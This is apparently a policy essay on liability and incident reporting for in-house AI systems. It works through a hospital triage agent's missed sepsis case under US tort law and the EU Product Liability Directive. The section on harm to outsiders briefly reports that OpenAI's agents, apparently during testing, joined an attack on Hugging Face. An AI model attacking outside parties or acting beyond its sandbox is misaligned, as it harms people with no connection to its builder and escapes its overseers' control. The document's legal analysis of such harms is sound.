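A regulator can collect reports about a product it hasn't reviewed. During the pandemic the FDA accepted reports from test developers, health workers and the public on every Covid-19 test, including those in use without its review. By the end of that year the agency had received more than 18,000 reports, according to GAO, and had issued ten letters warning laboratories and clinicians about specific safety concerns. A similar system for in-house AI would at least let hospitals learn from each other's mistakes, especially if they had built on the same language model.

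### How much reporting systems miss

Even so, the 18,000 reports surely covered only a small fraction of the wrong results. American laboratories had carried out more than 870 million molecular Covid-19 tests by May 2022. If one result in a thousand was wrong, that makes 870,000 wrong results, or 48 for every report. This comparison is rough, because the test count covers four more months than the count of reports and leaves out antigen tests, and one report could describe many wrong results. But one in a thousand is a low estimate of the error rate, and most people with a wrong result had no second test to reveal it.

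Reports about AI have a further weakness, which is that they often don't show whether the AI was at fault. Handley and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, read 429 reports from the FDA's database about devices that contain AI:

| What the report showed | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The AI may have contributed | 108 | 25% |
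| Too little information to tell | 148 | 35% |
| No sign that the AI contributed | 173 | 40% |

The database was designed for failures such as broken pumps and leaking valves. A nurse can describe a pump that stopped much more easily than a risk score that was too low, because the score looked like any other and the patient might have deteriorated anyway. The devices were also commercial, with a manufacturer who had a legal duty to report and a product name to search for. An in-house agent may have no name outside the hospital that built it.

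Public incident databases include some failures of in-house systems. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers and researchers maintain, has an entry for Robodebt. The database is useful for learning what kinds of things go wrong, but it relies mostly on news stories and other public documents, so it can record an in-house failure only after somebody has made it public.

### Why the known cases give no failure rate

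Nobody can calculate from these cases how often in-house systems fail. The number of known failures is the true number multiplied by the share that comes to light:

known failures = all failures × share that becomes public

Ten known failures could be half of a total of 20 or 1% of a total of 1,000. No one knows how many in-house systems exist either, so even the true number of failures would not give a failure rate. The EU's database of high-risk systems should eventually help count some of these systems, but it will leave out most hospital prediction models.

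The cases also can't show how good organisations are at finding their own faults. If insiders found and fixed 180 of 200 failures but published only 9, and outsiders found and published the other 20, outsiders would account for 20 of the 29 published failures.

| Found by | All failures | Public failures |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders | 180 | 9 |
| Outsiders | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 200 | 29 |

In this invented example, outsiders found 10% of all failures but 69% of those the public heard about. Someone who read only the news would conclude that organisations miss most of their own failures, when they caught 90% of them. The real figures could be much worse, and the news would look about the same.

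The table of cases also reflects how open companies are about their failures. OpenAI has two rows partly because it published a report and partly because several outside groups were watching it. A company with no known incidents may have excellent controls, or it may have told nobody about its failures. If readers treat every disclosure as proof of unusual carelessness, other companies will learn not to disclose.

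Estimating a failure rate would require sampling from a list of systems that includes those with no publicized failures. An inspector could pick hospitals at random, as Belgium's did, ask each for a list of its AI agents, and have independent clinicians check a random sample of each agent's cases. Checking a few hundred cases from each of several dozen hospitals would show more about how often such agents fail than collecting more stories like Duke's.

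## Who pays when an in-house system causes harm

Whether a patient harmed by a hospital's in-house agent is compensated depends on where she lives, what she can prove and whether a court sees the agent as part of her care or as a product. Suppose a woman comes to the emergency department with a fever and a racing heart. The hospital's triage agent classifies her illness as flu, rates her as non-urgent and orders no blood test, and the nurse accepts the rating. The woman has sepsis. She waits five hours for antibiotics, and her kidneys never fully recover.

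### Negligence claims against an American hospital

Her most obvious claim is malpractice, which is negligence by a health professional. She would have to show that the nurse fell below the standard of a competent nurse and that this caused her injury. If a competent nurse would have suspected sepsis whatever the screen showed, the agent's rating is a weak defense. Malpractice law mostly protects clinicians who follow accepted practice, and it is unclear when relying on an AI tool becomes accepted practice. Jurors may be more lenient than the law. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 people to judge invented cases, and the participants tended to think a doctor who had followed an AI's unusual advice had acted reasonably, even though the patient was harmed.

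She would probably sue the hospital too, because an employer is liable for its employees' negligence at work. Most nurses are employees. Many American doctors are contractors, but a hospital can still be liable for them if it presented them as its own staff. Because the hospital built the triage agent in-house, it is also liable for negligence by the programmers it employed to do so. If a vendor had built the agent, the vendor would be responsible for its own programmers' negligence.

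A hospital can also be negligent as an institution. It must check that doctors are competent before letting them practise there, and a court might extend this duty to AI. In *Parker v. St. Vincent Hospital*, a case about defective jaw implants, a New Mexico appeals court considered whether a hospital should investigate the devices its doctors choose. The court left the question open, partly because a hospital might only repeat the FDA's work with less data. A hospital that built its own agent can't use that argument, because the FDA has not reviewed the agent and nobody has more data on it than the hospital.

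Courts judge carelessness partly by what similar organisations do. Most American hospitals with predictive models report testing them on their own data, so a hospital that launched a model without testing it locally would look careless. Hospitals do not yet have a settled custom for testing agents.

### Proving that the delay caused the injury

In American civil courts, the woman normally also has to show that earlier treatment would more likely than not have saved her kidneys.

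Suppose that 20 of every 100 patients like her suffer lasting kidney damage even with prompt treatment, and that a five-hour delay raises the number to 30. Of the 30 patients injured after a delay, 20 would have been injured anyway. The chance that the delay caused any one patient's injury is therefore:

(30 − 20) ÷ 30 = 33%

That is below 50%, so she would lose. If the agent delayed treatment for 1,000 such patients, it would cause about 100 injuries, and the hospital could in principle win every case. Some states avoid this result by compensating patients for a lost chance of recovery. These figures are invented, but the problem is real for triage, because delayed treatment usually worsens an existing illness instead of causing a new one.

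### Product liability and the missing FDA approval

A patient suing for negligence must prove careless conduct, but under strict product liability the patient only has to prove that a product was defective and caused the injury. The best-known American statement of the strict liability rule, from 1965, applies to anyone who "sells" a defective product and is in the business of selling it. The hospital sells care and has never sold its agent. Courts have also been reluctant to treat medical software as a product, because a doctor makes the final decision.

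The woman would therefore struggle to use product liability against the hospital. The hospital could also use Judge Jordan's distinction between a service and a device here. If courts accepted that distinction in both settings, the hospital would avoid both FDA review and strict liability.

The hospital would still lack one protection that some manufacturers have. Federal law bars states from adding safety requirements to the federal ones for a medical device, and an injury claim under state law can amount to such a requirement. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court blocked claims over a heart catheter on this ground because the device had been through premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed claims over a pacemaker that the FDA had cleared only as equivalent to an older device. The FDA has never approved the triage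 agent, so the hospital can't argue that a state court is contradicting the agency's judgement.

This puts the hospital at little disadvantage, because most makers of commercial medical AI lack the protection too. Nearly all their devices reached the market through the equivalence route, and in 2024 only three AI devices had full approval.

### What American courts have decided

In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, Mello and Guha (2024) reviewed 803 court cases and found 51 decisions about physical injuries from software or AI. Some were from outside healthcare, and few involved AI. Courts did not seem to distinguish AI from ordinary software, so a ruling about a badly designed menu could affect a later case about a language model.

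In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the court upheld a claim that a confusing screen had led doctors to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not. In many other cases, patients could show that software had made an error but lost because they couldn't show which design flaw had caused it. Identifying the flaw will be harder with a language model, since its developers often can't explain why it gave a particular answer.

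*Sampson v. HeartWise* (2023) is closer to the triage agent's situation. A heart-screening program classified a young adult with a family history of heart defects as normal, and he died weeks later. The court let the claim that the physicians should have questioned the result go to trial. It dismissed an ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the licence left the final decision to the physicians. A hospital that writes its own software has no outside customer to pass responsibility to in this way.

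The most instructive case for in-house tools involves a laboratory's own genetic test. A boy in South Carolina began having seizures at about four months old. His neurologist suspected Dravet syndrome, a severe epilepsy often caused by a mutation in the SCN1A gene. In June 2007 Athena Diagnostics, later a subsidiary of Quest, tested the gene and reported a variant of unknown significance. The boy was taking carbamazepine, a drug doctors are advised not to give patients with Dravet syndrome, and he died after a seizure in January 2008. His mother, Amy Williams, first saw the report in September 2014, when she wanted genetic testing before another pregnancy. Athena then told her genetic counsellor that it now classified the variant as disease-causing.

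Williams sued in 2016, and the first issue was whether the time limit had passed. In South Carolina, a malpractice claim against a licensed health care provider expires six years after the event, even if the patient could not have known of the error. In 2018 the state's supreme court decided four to one that a laboratory doing diagnostic tests for a doctor counts as a licensed provider (FindLaw's *Williams v. Quest Diagnostics, Inc*). The dissenting judge objected that the laboratory never treats patients face to face. On the majority's view, any malpractice claim had expired in 2013, more than a year before Williams saw the report.

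She could still argue that the laboratory had made an administrative mistake, to which the six-year limit would not apply. Her expert pointed to Athena's internal lists, which showed it had reclassified the variant by April 2009. The lists cited a paper from March 2007, three months before the boy's report, and three of the paper's authors worked at Athena. The laboratory's side replied that the evidence in 2007 came from one earlier patient whose paternity nobody had confirmed, so scientists could not be sure the mutation was new in that patient.

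In *Belser v. Quest Diagnostics, Inc* (2020), the federal district court in South Carolina ruled for the laboratory without a trial. It found no evidence that the neurologist had received the report, so a different report might not have changed the boy's treatment. It also held that no reasonable jury could find the 2007 classification wrong, or treat any error as merely administrative. Williams could not rely on breaches of CLIA, because only the government can enforce that law.

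The judge may well have been right about the 2007 report. But the laboratory changed its conclusion in 2009, and the family learned of the change more than five years later, only because the mother asked. The expert also said he understood that the committee responsible for the lists had first become known in December 2019, nearly four years into the lawsuit. A patient suing over a hospital's AI agent would face similar difficulties, because she would need the hospital's records to find out which version of the agent had rated her and what staff knew about its errors.

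It is also hard to decide when the time limit for suing should start if a laboratory keeps reinterpreting old results. The Federal Judicial Center, which educates American judges, lists the original test, the reinterpretation and the moment someone contacts the patient as possible starting points. An agent's past errors raise the same question if a hospital discovers them when it tests a new version on old cases.

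### Europe treats the hospital as a manufacturer

The woman would have a better chance in the European Union, largely because of a Danish case about a failed kidney transplant. In 1990 Henning Veedfald was about to receive his brother's kidney when hospital staff ruined it by flushing it with a defective fluid made in another hospital's dispensary. The public authority that owned both hospitals argued that the fluid had never left its control and that it had not made the fluid for profit.

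The EU's highest court rejected both arguments in *Veedfald* (2001). A patient has to enter the hospital's "sphere of control" to be treated, so it doesn't matter whether the hospital made the product or bought it. Public funding also made no difference, because a private hospital would have been liable on the same facts. Agence Europe's *Hospitals must compensate patients victims of the use of defective products* (2001) reported that some experts called the ruling "revolutionary", though the ruling did not make hospitals strictly liable for their services in general.

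*Veedfald* interpreted a 1985 law, written when few people were thinking about software. The EU's new *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) states that software is a product, however the maker supplies it, and names AI systems as an example. Its definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product "for their own use". The directive also covers products made for publicly funded services. The triage agent meets these conditions, so the hospital would be strictly liable if a defect in the agent caused the woman's injury.

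A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, which includes a lapse of concentration, so the hospital could not simply blame a tired nurse. If a product is meant to prevent harm, as a smoke alarm is, its failure to do so also counts. A triage agent has a similar purpose, but every triage method misses some cases, and the Directive gives no acceptable error rate. The hospital would probably argue that its agent misses fewer cases than nurses do, but that argument would be convincing only if it had measured both.

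The Directive does most to help patients with evidence. Once the woman has made a plausible case, the court can order the hospital to disclose relevant evidence and to present it in an understandable form. In some situations the court must presume part of her case unless the hospital disproves it:

| Situation | What the court presumes | How it could arise with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital fails to disclose relevant evidence | The agent was defective | The hospital withholds the log of her visit |
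| The agent breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The agent was defective | The hospital never assessed the risk of nurses accepting wrong ratings |
| The injury came from an obvious malfunction | The agent was defective | The agent mixed up two patients |
| The agent was defective and the injury is typical of that defect | The defect caused the injury | The agent regularly missed sepsis |
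| Proof is excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever of the two is too difficult to prove | She would have to explain how a language model works |

The safety rule matters most for in-house devices. If a European hospital ignores the conditions of its exemption, the missing paperwork could help a patient win a claim against it.

The presumptions do not fully solve the woman's problem of proving causation. If there is a one-in-three chance that the delay damaged her kidneys, a judge might not call it a "likely" cause. Countries may also apply the rules differently. Finland and Sweden propose less demanding wording for the test of excessive difficulty, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Sweden reads the presumptions as in effect reversing the burden of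 proof, which the Directive is expressly meant to avoid.

Patients have three years to sue from when they knew or should have known about the injury, the defect and who was responsible. Williams's claim would have been less vulnerable under such a rule. In any case, the right to sue ends ten years after the product went into service, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

### Which systems and losses the Directive leaves out

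The Directive applies to products put into service after 9 December 2026, according to a European Parliament summary. Reed Smith reports a later correction that also includes products put into service on 9 December itself. Only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had written the Directive into national law by late summer, and five countries had made no known public progress. Germany's new law takes effect on 9 December and abolishes the limit on total compensation, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

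A triage agent that a hospital started using in November 2026 falls under the 1985 law, which does not say whether software is a product. But a substantially modified product counts as a new one. If the hospital later gave the agent an unplanned power, such as cancelling tests, that increased the risk, the new rules would apply from that day.

The Directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination, so an applicant whom a bank's hiring agent wrongly rejected would have to use discrimination law or national rules on fault. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims over AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

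Members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about reviving the withdrawn AI liability rules. Socialists and Greens called the withdrawal a mistake, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari said that the AI Act was already a full rulebook (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kokalari's argument is weak on compensation, because a fine under the AI Act doesn't pay the person who was harmed.

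Britain has kept the Consumer Protection Act 1987, its version of the 1985 law, but it is unclear whether software alone counts as "goods" under it. The British government took the patient's side in *Veedfald*, arguing that the hospital could just as well have bought the fluid. A patient in England would more likely sue the NHS trust for negligence, and a state-run scheme would normally pay if she won. Northern Ireland must adopt the new EU rules by 9 December 2026, according to *Transposition Time*, an update from the law firm CMS.

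### Sharing the bill with the model's vendor

The triage agent runs on an outside vendor's language model, and the hospital will want the vendor to pay part of any damages. Under the European Directive, the model is a component of the agent. If a defect in the model made the agent defective, the woman could claim the full amount from either the hospital or the vendor, and whichever paid could then try to recover a share from the other.

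The vendor has a good defence, however, because it isn't liable if the defect came from the finished product's design or from the instructions that the product's manufacturer gave it. The vendor would point out that it sold a general-purpose model and that the hospital wrote the triage rules, connected the records and decided which tests the agent could order. The hospital would have to show that the model itself was defective, for example because an update had made it ignore part of a patient's history. It could show this only if it had tested the agent before and after the update.

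A hospital that builds on a free open-source model may have nobody to share the cost of any harm with. The Directive exempts free software supplied outside a commercial activity but still holds the hospital responsible for defects in that software.

Contracts can change who finally pays. In Europe they can't limit what the injured person may claim, but a hospital and a vendor can normally agree how to divide the cost. Mello and Guha advise American hospitals to negotiate contracts that make the developer pay for errors in the model's output and the hospital pay for poor deployment or misuse. They argue that hospitals have bargaining power because so many AI developers want their business and their data. This is plausible for a start-up selling a sepsis alert, but much less so for a large AI company whose model serves millions of customers on standard terms. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives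 an example from banking, where JPMorgan leaves losses from an AI agent with the customer.

Mello and Guha's division is also hard to apply to an in-house agent. When the agent rated the woman as non-urgent, the model produced the rating, but it was following the hospital's instructions. The two sides would need to agree in their contract how to decide whose fault an error was and which records each must keep for that purpose.

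Some vendors of finished tools accept liability. Digital Diagnostics, which sells an AI system that detects diabetic eye disease, carries malpractice insurance and takes responsibility for injuries the system causes. A hospital that builds its own agent gives up the chance to buy a tool whose vendor accepts liability.

Insurers could partly replace the missing outside reviewer. An insurer that covered many hospitals could refuse to insure an untested agent, and it would see claims from all those hospitals. But insurers have little past data for setting premiums. Large American hospital systems are also the most able to build agents, and many of them insure themselves, at least for the first part of any loss.

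### When the builder is a government

Governments have defences that private hospitals lack. Nobody can sue the US federal government without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 gives that consent for ordinary negligence by federal employees, so a veteran could claim if a doctor relied carelessly on a false summary from VA GPT. But the Act excludes decisions that involve policy judgement, and the government could argue that deciding how much to test a chat tool was such a decision. If that argument succeeded, the veteran could still challenge the doctor's conduct, but not the decision to give the doctor an untested tool.

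The Robodebt scheme led to much larger payments than any known case about a hospital's software. In 2020, the Australian government settled a class action without admitting liability. It agreed to refund or cancel unlawful debts and to pay A$112 million in compensation, an average of a few hundred dollars per person. In September 2025, it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

After the royal commission published evidence of what officials knew, the victims used it to reopen their case and allege deliberate abuse of public office, and they then got the second settlement. Compensation on this scale therefore depended on a public inquiry that could demand documents. The settlement came too late to serve as a warning, since the scheme had ended in 2019.

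The EU's Product Liability Directive would not have helped most Robodebt victims, because it does not cover purely financial losses like theirs. Where the Directive does apply, a public hospital cannot escape liability under *Veedfald* merely because taxpayers fund it.

### Harm to people outside the organisation

An internal agent can also harm people who have no connection with its builder. When OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, they harmed a company that had not bought the system.

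The European Directive would offer Hugging Face little, because only individuals can claim under it and it does not cover data used for professional purposes. A developer can also escape liability by proving that it never put the product into service, and it could argue this about a model still being tested. A company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on national rules about fault. In the United States it could sue for negligence, but courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses when the two sides had no contract.

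*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes growing debate over who should be responsible when AI agents cause harm during testing, before commercial release. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, wants a liability law that covers testing and development. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has floated a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Strict liability suits this kind of harm well. Hugging Face could do nothing to make OpenAI's sandbox safer, and proving that OpenAI was careless would require access to OpenAI's records.

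### Can the threat of a lawsuit replace review before use?

Supporters of light regulation sometimes argue that organisations will test their AI properly if they have to pay for the harm it does. In one respect, this argument is stronger for in-house systems than for products, because a hospital that builds its own agent is responsible for nearly everything except the underlying model. If it bought the agent instead, it and the vendor could blame each other, and each might hope the other would pay.

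In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explained when lawsuits control risk better than rules do. Lawsuits work well when an organisation knows more about its risks than a regulator does, and a hospital usually knows its own agent best. They also cost nothing when no harm occurs, while a regulator has to review safe tools as well as dangerous ones. But lawsuits work badly when the organisation can't pay for the worst outcome or is likely to avoid being sued. A hospital can usually pay for one patient's injury, but an AI company might be unable to pay for a catastrophe.

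The chance of escaping a lawsuit matters most for the triage agent. What the hospital can expect to pay is roughly:

harm done × share of victims who claim × share of claims that succeed

Suppose a fault in the agent causes $5 million of harm a year, and a $1 million validation programme would prevent it. The programme is worth its cost, but if one victim in ten makes a claim and half of those win, the hospital pays only $250,000 and saves money by skipping the programme.

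A claim rate of one in ten is probably too high. Localio and colleagues (1991) compared medical records with malpractice claims in New York and estimated that fewer than 2% of negligent injuries led to a claim. Those injuries came from ordinary medical care. The woman with sepsis might be even less likely to claim, because she may never learn that an agent had rated her.

The calculation leaves out some reasons for hospitals to be careful. Most staff do not want to hurt patients, a lawsuit damages a hospital's reputation, and American juries sometimes award very large sums. Even so, a hospital's lawyers might prefer that nobody write down the agent's mistakes. Many American states try to keep mistakes from going unrecorded by barring a hospital's internal quality reviews from court. That encourages honest reviews, but it can also keep the woman from seeing the document that best explains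 what happened to her.

European patients will get more help with evidence, but some gaps in compensation will remain. In *Decoding U.S. Tort Liability in Healthcare's Black-Box AI Era*, Duffourc and Gerke (2024) compared American law with the EU's proposals at the time and found that a patient in either place could go without compensation when an AI worked as designed and its maker had followed the safety rules. This could easily happen with an in-house agent that meets its hospital's target but still misses one patient in a hundred.

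Lawsuits can't replace checking agents before use as long as most victims don't know they have a claim. Hospitals could reduce the problem cheaply by telling patients when an agent helped set their urgency level and by keeping a record of what it did. If a hospital later found that its agent had missed cases of sepsis, it could use those records to find the patients and tell them.
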